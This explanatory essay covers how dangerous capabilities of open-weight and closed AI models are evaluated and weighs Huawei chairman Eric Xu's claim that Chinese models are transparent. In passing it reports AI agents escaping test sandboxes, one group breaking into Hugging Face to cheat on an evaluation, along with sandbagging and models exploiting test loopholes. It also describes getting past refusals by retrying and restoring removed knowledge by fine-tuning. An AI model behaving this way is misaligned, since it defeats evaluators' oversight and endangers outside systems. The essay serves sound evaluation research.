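# Open-weight and closed AI models: who can know what a model is capable of

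## What are open-weight and closed models, and how is a dangerous capability tested?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, while many of the leading Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot, are open-weight. The form of release affects who can find out whether a model might help people break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. In September 2026, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, called Chinese models relatively transparent and said that perhaps only US companies know how sophisticated their own models are.

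### Weights, and who holds them

A modern language model is a large network of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the model's output for any input. Two Chinese models released in 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, each have more than two trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

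Nobody can tell what a model can do just by reading its weights. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but they do not program the model's abilities directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers by more than 100 experts, notes that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood. Holding the weights therefore lets a person investigate what the model can do, but does not by itself tell them.

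The same survey describes levels of release from complete secrecy to complete openness. At the closed end, a company keeps a model for itself, as Google did with Flamingo. At the next level, the public can use a model only inside one application, such as the image generator Midjourney. Other companies sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs to the hosted model and get outputs back. Some of these companies also let customers fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on data they choose, without giving them the weights. At the next level, which matters most here, the developer posts the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1. A few developers release more than the weights. The BigScience project also published the training data and code of its model BLOOM, under a licence that restricts some uses. A fully open model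 comes with its weights, training data and code, and has no restrictions.

A model can move along this range. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are published, a developer cannot in practice make the model closed again, because it cannot call back copies that other people have stored.

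Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open-source", though most don't strictly qualify. Open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers edit to change the program. A model's weights are closer to the finished program, though unlike most finished programs they are fairly easy to alter by further training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to share the data itself if they have no right to. Most downloadable models come with only the weights, or little more. Meta's Llama models include the code for running them but not for training them, and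 their licence is restrictive.

Tse and colleagues, who include a leading Chinese developer, also note that most frontier models people call open source are only open-weight. James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, uses a sharper term for the practice, "open distribution".

A model's openness is also separate from its capability. The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time, including any that only their developers have seen. Both open and closed models can be at the frontier or well behind it. Because closed models have been more capable on average, people can easily credit or blame openness for something that is due to a model being a few months behind.

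### How a test for a dangerous capability works

Finding security flaws in software is an ordinary professional skill, and people who defend networks welcome a model that has it. It becomes a dangerous capability only in relation to some harm and somebody who might cause it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno proposes a useful rule, which is to ask whether the model weakens an existing barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. Detailed laboratory guidance may do little for a person with no laboratory but help a trained team that already has the equipment a good deal.

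Developers therefore begin a test by choosing a harm and a person or group who might cause it, a stage they call threat modelling. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large AI companies, explains that the developer's staff work through possible attacks with specialists to find the bottleneck, the step at which most would-be attackers would fail. For a biological weapon, the specialists might conclude that novices fail at hands-on laboratory work.

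Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital or help anyone grow a real pathogen, so they build tasks that stand in for the harm. The cheapest are sets of questions with known answers, on topics such as practical biology research or knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. A more demanding test targets the bottleneck directly by checking whether the model can talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The most expensive tests simulate a long stretch of the attack and measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

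A test's result can depend on which task stands in for the dangerous capability. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when researchers had 153 participants do laboratory work, they found that using mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages. Both results may well be right, since writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills. The laboratory result may also no longer hold for newer, stronger models.

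Once the testers have the tasks, they try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called elicitation. They may reword the instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, allow it many attempts, or fine-tune it on similar problems. A determined attacker would do the same, so a half-hearted test would understate the danger.

Finally, testers need to compare a raw score with something, such as the scores of human experts or an earlier model. If the new model does consistently worse on the relevant tests than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may reasonably stop testing there. Several large companies have also committed in advance to capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Crossing a threshold is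 supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. But because the thresholds are described in words, someone, usually the company, has to judge whether a numerical score meets them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test that went through all of these stages. The harm was a break-in at a company, which AISI represented with a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Most models got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a rough measure of how much computing it has used). AISI then compared how far each model got on average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, got about as far as Claude Opus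 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

### What a low score can mean

A model can do badly on such a test even though it has the dangerous capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this a false negative in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It can happen in a few ways.

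The model may have refused. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and many add filters that block certain questions or answers. A refusal scores zero, so in a table of results it can look the same as a failure. Refusal is usually the easiest explanation to check, because the tester can read what the model wrote. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking exercises, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering, and AISI got round this by retrying a few times. With a closed model that has stronger protections, an outside tester may need the developer to switch them off.

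Testers may also miss a capability because they stop the model too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined what happens when testers let models work for longer. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and a few tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent frontier model, this rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, with no change to the model itself.

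This suggests a rough check of whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. If it has flattened, the tester has better grounds for thinking that the limit lies in the model. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of all the models AISI tried flattened within the usual budget. The check is only rough because different tools or fine-tuning might still raise the plateau.

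The explanation that most troubles researchers is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, for instance by hiding a capability that would lead its developer to restrict it. Sandbagging is hard to study because a model that did it well would look like one that could not do the task. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to withhold hard-to-find flaws when scanning code, which gave researchers known cases for testing methods of drawing out hidden knowledge. The study provides evidence about those methods but does not show that ordinary models sandbag. The concern still has some basis, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

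Even when none of these applies, a failure can be hard to interpret. In the simulated break-in, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger Claude model as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Someone who gave the model better planning software might get past the second problem but not the first. AISI also said it had not specially tuned its set-up for the open-weight models, and so had probably underestimated them slightly.

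Success is much easier to interpret than failure, because a model that completes a task has shown it can do it. The exceptions are contamination, where the test questions were in the training data, and cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

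### Three meanings of "transparent"

People who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. The first is that outsiders can inspect it by running it as often as they like, looking at its internal states, and retraining it to see what changes. The second is that the developer has publicly documented how it made the model, including what data it used, what it filtered out and how the training went. The third is that the developer has shared what it knows about the risks, including its own test results, how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities in those tests, and the weaknesses it found in its safeguards.

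Charnock and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating access to a model from information about it, either of which a company can grant or withhold. They count both the training data and the company's internal test results as information, but the two help outsiders in different ways. Outsiders who can inspect a model can produce their own evidence, and knowing the training data helps them decide where to look. For example, they would ask different questions about a model whose developer removed virology papers from the data than about one whose developer kept them. The developer's test results give outsiders an existing answer, but it is only as reliable as the tests and the developer's candour. A developer that never tested for a danger has no results to share, even if the model's weights are open.

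OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a company can be open to different degrees about a model's weights, how it was made and its risks. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019, and anyone can now download, run and retrain them. It did not publish the training data, so outsiders can see much less of how the models were made than of the models themselves. To test the risks, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the models to behave as badly as it could manage, and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. Because the weights are public, a team with the skill, computing power and suitable training data can repeat the experiment and see whether its versions reach a higher level of capability than OpenAI's did. It is therefore fair to call gpt-oss either transparent or not, depending on which kind of openness is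 meant.

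## What did Eric Xu argue, and does it follow?

Xu made his remark about transparency on 17 September 2026 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. It was part of his answer to a journalist who asked what Huawei thought of recent calls by leading US developers to slow AI down. Huawei had just announced a new system for training large models, and the other questions in its summary of the session were about chips and computing systems.

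### The calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had set off the latest round of these calls five days earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that since roughly the summer AI systems had been speeding up the building of their own successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and thought that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to hold back new capabilities until safety work caught up, and to begin by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that Sam Altman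 of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, and that President Trump did not.

The reaction in China was hostile. The state newspaper China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Reuters journalists Hall, Pan and Baptista found Chinese researchers similarly arguing that a slowdown at the frontier would help US companies keep their lead. Amodei's own words give these critics some support. He promised that the United States could pace development without losing its lead, and he wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to have room to slow down, a passage Zilan Qian cites in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the plan requires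 China to stay behind. That is a good objection to the plan, but it has no bearing on whether the dangers are real.

Xu was milder. He does not accuse the Americans of bad faith in either published account of his answer. He allowed that they might be worried about something real that people in China could not yet see.

### Two versions of the answer

In Huawei's (2026) English summary of the session, published on 30 September, Xu says that Chinese models are largely open-source and that "their progress is relatively transparent". He suggests that because the main US developers have more computing power, maybe only they know how sophisticated their models are. He also says that the market's feeling about AI risk might be weaker in China than in the United States. In his view, Chinese developers need to speed up to reach a level where they could feel the risks too, and then maybe they will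 feel as the Americans do. He adds that developers must balance progress against risk and make sure that AI serves good ends.

Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), published the day Xu spoke, doesn't mention open-source models or transparency, and his answer there begins with computing power. Reuters also quotes Xu as saying that the type of risk Americans perceive may be one that Chinese developers "cannot" perceive, which is stronger than anything about risk in Huawei's version. Huawei's version is firmer about the response, with Chinese developers needing to speed up, whereas in Reuters' they "may need" to.

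Journalists choose what to quote and companies tidy up what their executives say, so none of this is sinister. Xu very probably did make the remark about openness, which ITHome, a Chinese technology site, also found in an account of the session that Huawei posted on 5 October. But the comparison is useful because the Reuters version is a complete argument without that remark. Computing power and a gap in capability are enough to conclude that Chinese developers should hurry.

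On the most charitable reading, openness lets Xu answer the suspicion that people in China are calm only because their companies are hiding something. He can reply that anyone can download the models. On this reading, the calm in China is well informed, and the alarm in the United States comes from private knowledge.

### The argument, step by step

Put in order, Xu's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

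1. Chinese AI models are largely open-source.
2. So the progress of Chinese models is relatively transparent.
3. The main US developers have more computing power.
4. So perhaps only those developers know how advanced their own models are.
5. People in China perhaps feel the risks of AI less than people in the United States do.
6. So Chinese developers should speed up until they reach a level at which they would feel the risks too.

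Xu says "maybe" or "might" about what US companies know and how people in China feel, so it would be unfair to treat his conjecture as a finding. He also calls only *progress* transparent, not risk. Testing a downloaded model's programming shows how far it has progressed, but not what it would do for someone trying to make a weapon. Xu did not say that Chinese models are safer to trust because their dangers are visible, so it is a mistake to cite him for that claim.

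The claim about Chinese models is broadly right if "open-source" just means open-weight. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that heads of Chinese labs told the society's visitors at the conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models. But the policy may not last, because the same report mentions public accounts that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. If Beijing imposed them, Chinese models might become less open just as they became more dangerous.

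Publishing weights lets outsiders see a finished model when it comes out, but not the models still in training. This matters because what frightens Amodei most, AI that builds better AI, happens inside a company before any release. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told his staff in July that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. Z.AI publishes weights, but outsiders could download every model it has released and still not know how that project was going.

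### Computing power, and the man who sells it

People on opposite sides of the rivalry agree that the United States has more computing power. Anthropic says so in a policy paper arguing for tighter US export controls, and Qian, who thinks Americans exaggerate China's strengths, says advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint on Chinese developers. Practitioners who met the Asia Society's visitors in Shanghai estimated that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones.

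More computing power lets a company train stronger models, and more of them, but it does not follow that only the US companies know how advanced their models are. Whether other people can examine a model depends on what the company releases. OpenAI has a great deal of computing power, but many people outside it know what gpt-oss can do. A company with a tenth of that computing power could keep a model entirely to itself.

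Computing power does affect secrecy indirectly. A company that has the computing power for many large training runs will probably have, at any given time, a better model than the ones it sells, and outsiders cannot test it. This is the best reading of Xu's "only they themselves know". It also explains how he can say that Chinese models are behind without contradicting himself. He can judge from released US models the least that US companies can do, but he cannot know how much further they have got in private. The companies themselves may not know either. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has warned that they may not see in advance when a model will cross its limits.

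Xu has a commercial interest in the subject, because AI developers who speed up will need more of what Huawei makes. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the machines that train AI models, in a chip market that Reuters puts at $50 billion, and it owes much of its share to US restrictions on Nvidia's exports. In the same session, Xu said that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to data Huawei had collected, and predicted that a lot of model training would run on the company's new systems from next year. His colleague Liao Heng expected six or seven Chinese labs to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) within two years.

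As a sales pitch, Xu's argument was odd, because he also said that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand at home. But a company that can't meet demand still gains when demand grows, and Xu did say he hoped the supply chain would expand faster. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown, ITHome reported. Those asking for a slowdown had something to gain too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to check everyone's reasoning carefully, but they don't show where it goes wrong.

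### Open or closed, ahead or behind

The main problem with Xu's contrast is that the open models are also some months behind the closed ones. If outsiders know more about the Chinese models, that could be because their weights are public, or because months of experience with stronger models have shown people what to look for.

Open-weight models that trail the leading closed ones, such as gpt-oss and those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, are the easiest for outsiders to learn about. Outsiders have the weights, and they usually start with a fair idea of what they may find, because a closed model reached a similar level earlier and its developer or testers described what it could do. For the same reason, little that they find will surprise the leading closed developers.

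How much outsiders can learn about a closed frontier model depends on whether the developer has released it. If it has, customers and testers can measure a good deal through the API, as far as the safeguards let them. Qian can say that the index from the research group Epoch AI has consistently shown China well behind because Epoch can place closed American models and open Chinese ones on a single scale. If the developer has not released the model, only its own staff and the people they invite can test it. Xu's remark fits this case well, and it would fit a Chinese company's unreleased model equally well.

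Closed models behind the frontier get little attention. Outsiders cannot test an old one such as Google's Flamingo, but they can put a rough upper limit on how dangerous it is because anybody can now use a better model. A new model that a smaller company keeps private is harder to assess. Outsiders may assume that it is behind the frontier, but they can base that only on the company's reputation and budget.

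Nobody currently publishes the weights of a frontier model. If a developer did, outsiders could test the most capable model in existence and would know more about the frontier than they do now. But neither they nor anyone else who downloaded it could learn about its dangers in advance from a stronger model. A university team or a criminal group might be the first to discover a new danger. Xu's advice leads to this situation if Chinese developers follow it, catch up and keep publishing their weights. His answer does not mention this possibility, although it combines his two themes, openness and speed.

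Outsiders can learn more about a closed model if its developer publishes the weights, however capable the model is. If the model stays closed and falls behind, they have less reason to worry about it but learn nothing new. Neither result depends on the developer's country.

### Feeling less risk

Xu's belief that risk feels more remote in China has independent support. A few days before he spoke, Qian had told the Wall Street Journal that because progress is faster and closer to the frontier in the United States, people in US labs "may see more dangerous things" than people in Chinese ones. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) cites her remark alongside Xu's as a sign that people outside Huawei shared the premise. Some engineers at the leading Chinese labs also told the Journal that an existential threat seemed a distant concern while they were still behind.

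But Stan's main point leaves out Qian's remark that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If she is right, Chinese developers may feel less risk because their models are less dangerous or because they do not look as hard for danger. These explanations call for different remedies. If developers are not looking as hard, a faster pace would give them stronger models without changing their habits. Xu's argument depends on the feeling of lower risk coming from weaker models, but he gives no evidence that it does.

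There is some evidence against it. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) judges the leading Chinese models nearly as powerful as the American ones, and thinks they probably carry many of the same risks, including helping terrorists with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August, according to CNA, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round the sandbox, or sealed-off test environment, in which AISI was testing it. The trouble at Hugging Face began with the same sort of behaviour. The Kimi incident was less serious than OpenAI's, but it suggests that developers in China could perceive this type of risk if they looked for it.

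Chan attributes the calm to Chinese companies' expectations. They have limited computing power and see slower progress around them, so they believe AI is a long way from improving itself out of human control. That belief is reasonable for companies with few chips, but it is about the future and does not imply that today's Chinese models are harmless.

### Must one build a dangerous model to learn of its dangers?

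Xu's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that Chinese developers can learn about the risks only by building models that have them. The best support for it comes from Amodei, who thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone seriously. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A defender of Xu can say that Chinese developers are now in that position relative to the Americans, and that a slowdown would give them time but nothing worth studying. The defender can add that Chinese developers' American competitors hold most of the evidence for the American warnings, and that nobody should slow down on a competitor's word.

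The comparison with bacteria does not fit Chinese models very well. Amodei thought models were too weak to study until they could act as agents, cheat and attack computers, and the Chinese models now available are well past that point. They are months behind the American frontier, while the models he thought too weak are more than three years old.

If Chinese models lack dangerous capabilities, as Xu suggests, their developers have nothing of this kind to fix yet, but they need warning of what is coming. If the models already have some of these capabilities, the developers can study them now. Either way, feeling no risk doesn't give the developers a reason to go faster.

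Warnings about AI do cross borders, and Chinese officials have taken its dangers seriously without waiting for a Chinese model to demonstrate them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, the Chinese government reacted with alarm before any Chinese company had an equivalent. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of sandboxes and attack real systems, which is close to what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Since 2024 the regulator's framework has also included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control.

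Mythos provides a better argument for speed than the one Xu gave. If a rival's model can find holes in your software, you will want an equally good model to find them first. I think this is a serious reason to catch up. Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, and in August Z.AI said it had done so.

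## What can outsiders learn from a model's weights that they cannot learn from an API?

A successful test proves that a model has an ability whether the tester used the weights or an API. This is an exception to the assumption behind Xu's contrast, that people can find out more about a model they can download than about one they can only send questions to. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, considered six research aims and judged a closed model fully sufficient for only two, namely this kind of existence proof and producing candidate solutions that somebody can then check.

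Access to the weights helps most when a model fails a test. Through an ordinary API, a tester can see when the model openly refuses, but otherwise has few ways to tell whether it lacks the ability or has the ability but didn't show it.

### What any download gives

People who download a model get some advantages even if they never look inside it. The most basic is that the model stays the same. Developers of closed models update them often and do not always announce it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Changes to hosted models seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports dozens of unexplained shifts among hundreds of API endpoints,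 the addresses programs use to reach hosted models.

Outsiders who download a model's weights can also test it without the systems a company puts around it. A closed service may add hidden instructions to each question, filter the answers, search the web or pass a question to a different model. When the service gives a useless answer about a virus, an outsider can't tell whether the model or something around it is responsible. Someone running the weights on their own machine knows that the answer came from the model. But a service with good tools may do more than its model can do alone, so a tester who doesn't build similar tools may underestimate the danger.

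With a fixed model and known settings, other people can rerun a test and check the result. Their results may not match exactly, since differences in hardware and software can change a model's output. But they can at least investigate a disagreement, which is hard when the only copy of the model is on a company's servers.

Finally, a tester with the weights needs nobody's permission to run tests, so the developer cannot set a deadline, limit the number of questions or suspend the tester's account for asking alarming ones. The tester does need enough computing power to run the model, which is expensive for the largest models.

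### Degrees of access

An API can give an outsider much more than text if the developer wants it to. A company can grant an external evaluator access to a model and information about it, and Charnock and colleagues add time as a third thing it can grant.

Evaluators can have several levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The company can make this much more useful by supplying a version without refusal training or by switching off its filters. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each token, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets evaluators study and change everything, including the activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it processes an input, and the gradients,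 which measure how a small change to any input or weight would alter the output. Evaluators can use activations to look for signs of knowledge that the model's answers don't show. They can use gradients to search methodically for inputs that produce a given behaviour, instead of guessing from outputs alone.

The information can cover the finished product's set-up and safeguards, as well as training data and test results. It ranges from a bare statement about the company's results to full reports and transcripts. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually have time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

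They then combine the three into access levels, which they match to the Code's requirement that companies give evaluators "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with copies from several stages of training, a version without refusal training, and control over the filters | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the product's standing instructions, statements about internal tests, some detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
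| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities and sampling settings | Adds the company's testing methods and more of the product's settings | At least 20 working days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, freer retraining and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

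A downloaded model does not fit anywhere on this scale. Testers have more access to the model than at AL3, since they have their own copy. But they may have less information than even at AL1, because many developers publish little besides the weights. Most downloads also lack the copies from earlier in training that AL1 includes. Testers have unlimited time, but they usually start on the day of release, when it is too late to advise the developer against releasing.

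Evaluators who lack access, time or information can only partly make up for it with more of the others. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities make results less noisy, so an evaluator with only a few days can reach a firm conclusion from fewer runs. But they expect evaluators without white-box access to have great trouble finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even with all the training data.

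### Why black-box access might not be enough

The claim that evaluators need more than a model's outputs goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper's main reason is that nobody can try every possible input, so testing can show that a model has a flaw but cannot guarantee that it has none. It also argues that results depend heavily on which questions the evaluator thinks of, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

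Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, to illustrate what white-box access could add. A black-box tester who suspects that a model panders to conservatives and liberals can collect examples of it doing so, but finding none doesn't settle whether it panders. A white-box tester could check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to suit those politics. This is better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of answers without pandering, although Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading activations are imperfect.

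A company can give outsiders this kind of access without publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues, who argue for such access, propose letting evaluators run white-box tests through a special API that doesn't let them copy the model, or at the developer's offices under confidentiality rules.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and asks when deeper access is needed. This is reasonable for a closed model, at least while its weights are secure. If criminals can reach the model only through the API, the evaluator needs to know what they could get out of it that way. Black-box testing is a poor way to assess an open-weight model, because people who want to misuse the model can retrain it.

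Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research and did not run their own comparison. Later experiments have supported their claims about fine-tuning more clearly than their claims about reading a model's internals.

### One answer in 10,000

Even the simplest kind of deeper access, seeing a model's probabilities, can save a lot of work. At each step of an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software running it then usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request nearly every time but give a real answer once in 10,000 tries.

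A tester who can only sample, that is, ask repeatedly and read what comes back, has a 0.9999 chance of missing that answer on each try. The chance of missing it on every one of *n* tries is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% probability of seeing the answer at least once, the chance of missing it every time has to fall to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The tester therefore needs about 30,000 tries for a single question. A tester who stops after 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing the answer. A set of 300 such questions would take about nine million tries.

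A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can find the chance of a particular answer with one calculation, by multiplying together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, its chance is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, obtained such figures with a single pass through the model.

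This method requires the tester to know which answer to look for. A tester who doesn't know how to make the weapon can't write down the sentence to check. The model could also express the same dangerous information in thousands of ways, each with its own small probability, and the risk depends on their total. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of one chosen sentence may differ from the chance of any useful answer. A simulated break-in with 32 steps and many possible routes has no single text to check.

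*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution to this problem. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open-weight models. With one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, as each gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 tries per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

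To avoid asking 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues made an altered copy of each model that gave harmful answers far more often. They sampled from the copy and corrected for the alteration. If an answer was 100 times as likely from the copy as from the original, each appearance counted as one hundredth. This let them estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. A program judged which answers were harmful, so nobody had to write them in advance. But the requests included tasks such as drafting a deceptive email, and the results reflect the models' willingness to help more than whether the help would work. The method also requires access to the model's internals to make the copy, and to its probabilities to make the correction. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs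 no altered copy. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare result.

A developer of a closed model can do all of this privately. Most of Jones's team worked at Anthropic, and they used Claude models to test whether a small evaluation could predict rare failures in a much larger one. They used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Some APIs also give customers token probabilities, which researchers used to monitor endpoints for unannounced changes. Outsiders who have the weights can always compute these probabilities, whereas an API provider can stop supplying them.

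### Fine-tuning and forgotten knowledge

Fine-tuning can show whether a model still has an ability that its developer tried to remove. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods for making a model forget biology that could help with weapons. They saved a copy at eight stages of each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 techniques, five that relied on the wording of the input and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

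The knowledge test used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would get 25%. The original model got 70% right, while the best version from each of the eight forgetting methods got between 24% and 32%. The most effective prompts raised none of the eight above 39%, but the most effective changes to the models raised seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently. A tester using prompts would have put one model at 38%, when fine-tuning could bring it to 71%, about where it had started.

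The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompts on 64 of the 65 models. Because this was partly a test against familiar prompting techniques, Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with private techniques from AISI that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models.

The experiment gives good reason to think that the model already had most of the biology knowledge it showed after fine-tuning on biology papers. A single training step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and a model is unlikely to learn a subject from one step. Longer training on better data is more likely to teach the model new material, so a tester who fine-tunes for weeks on expert material measures the model together with that material. For an open-weight model, that may be the right thing to measure, provided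 that likely attackers could get such material too.

In this experiment the advantage came from access to the weights. Che and colleagues did not need the original training data, and changing the models took less computation than the leading methods of searching for prompts. A developer of a closed model could give outsiders part of this advantage by letting them fine-tune through an API. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, partly because some companies have already offered it.

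The main weakness of the evidence is that every model came from one small Llama model, and a much larger one might behave differently. The experiment is also not an independent check on the earlier claim, since Stephen Casper of MIT worked on the experiment, the 2024 argument for deeper access, and Charnock's taxonomy.

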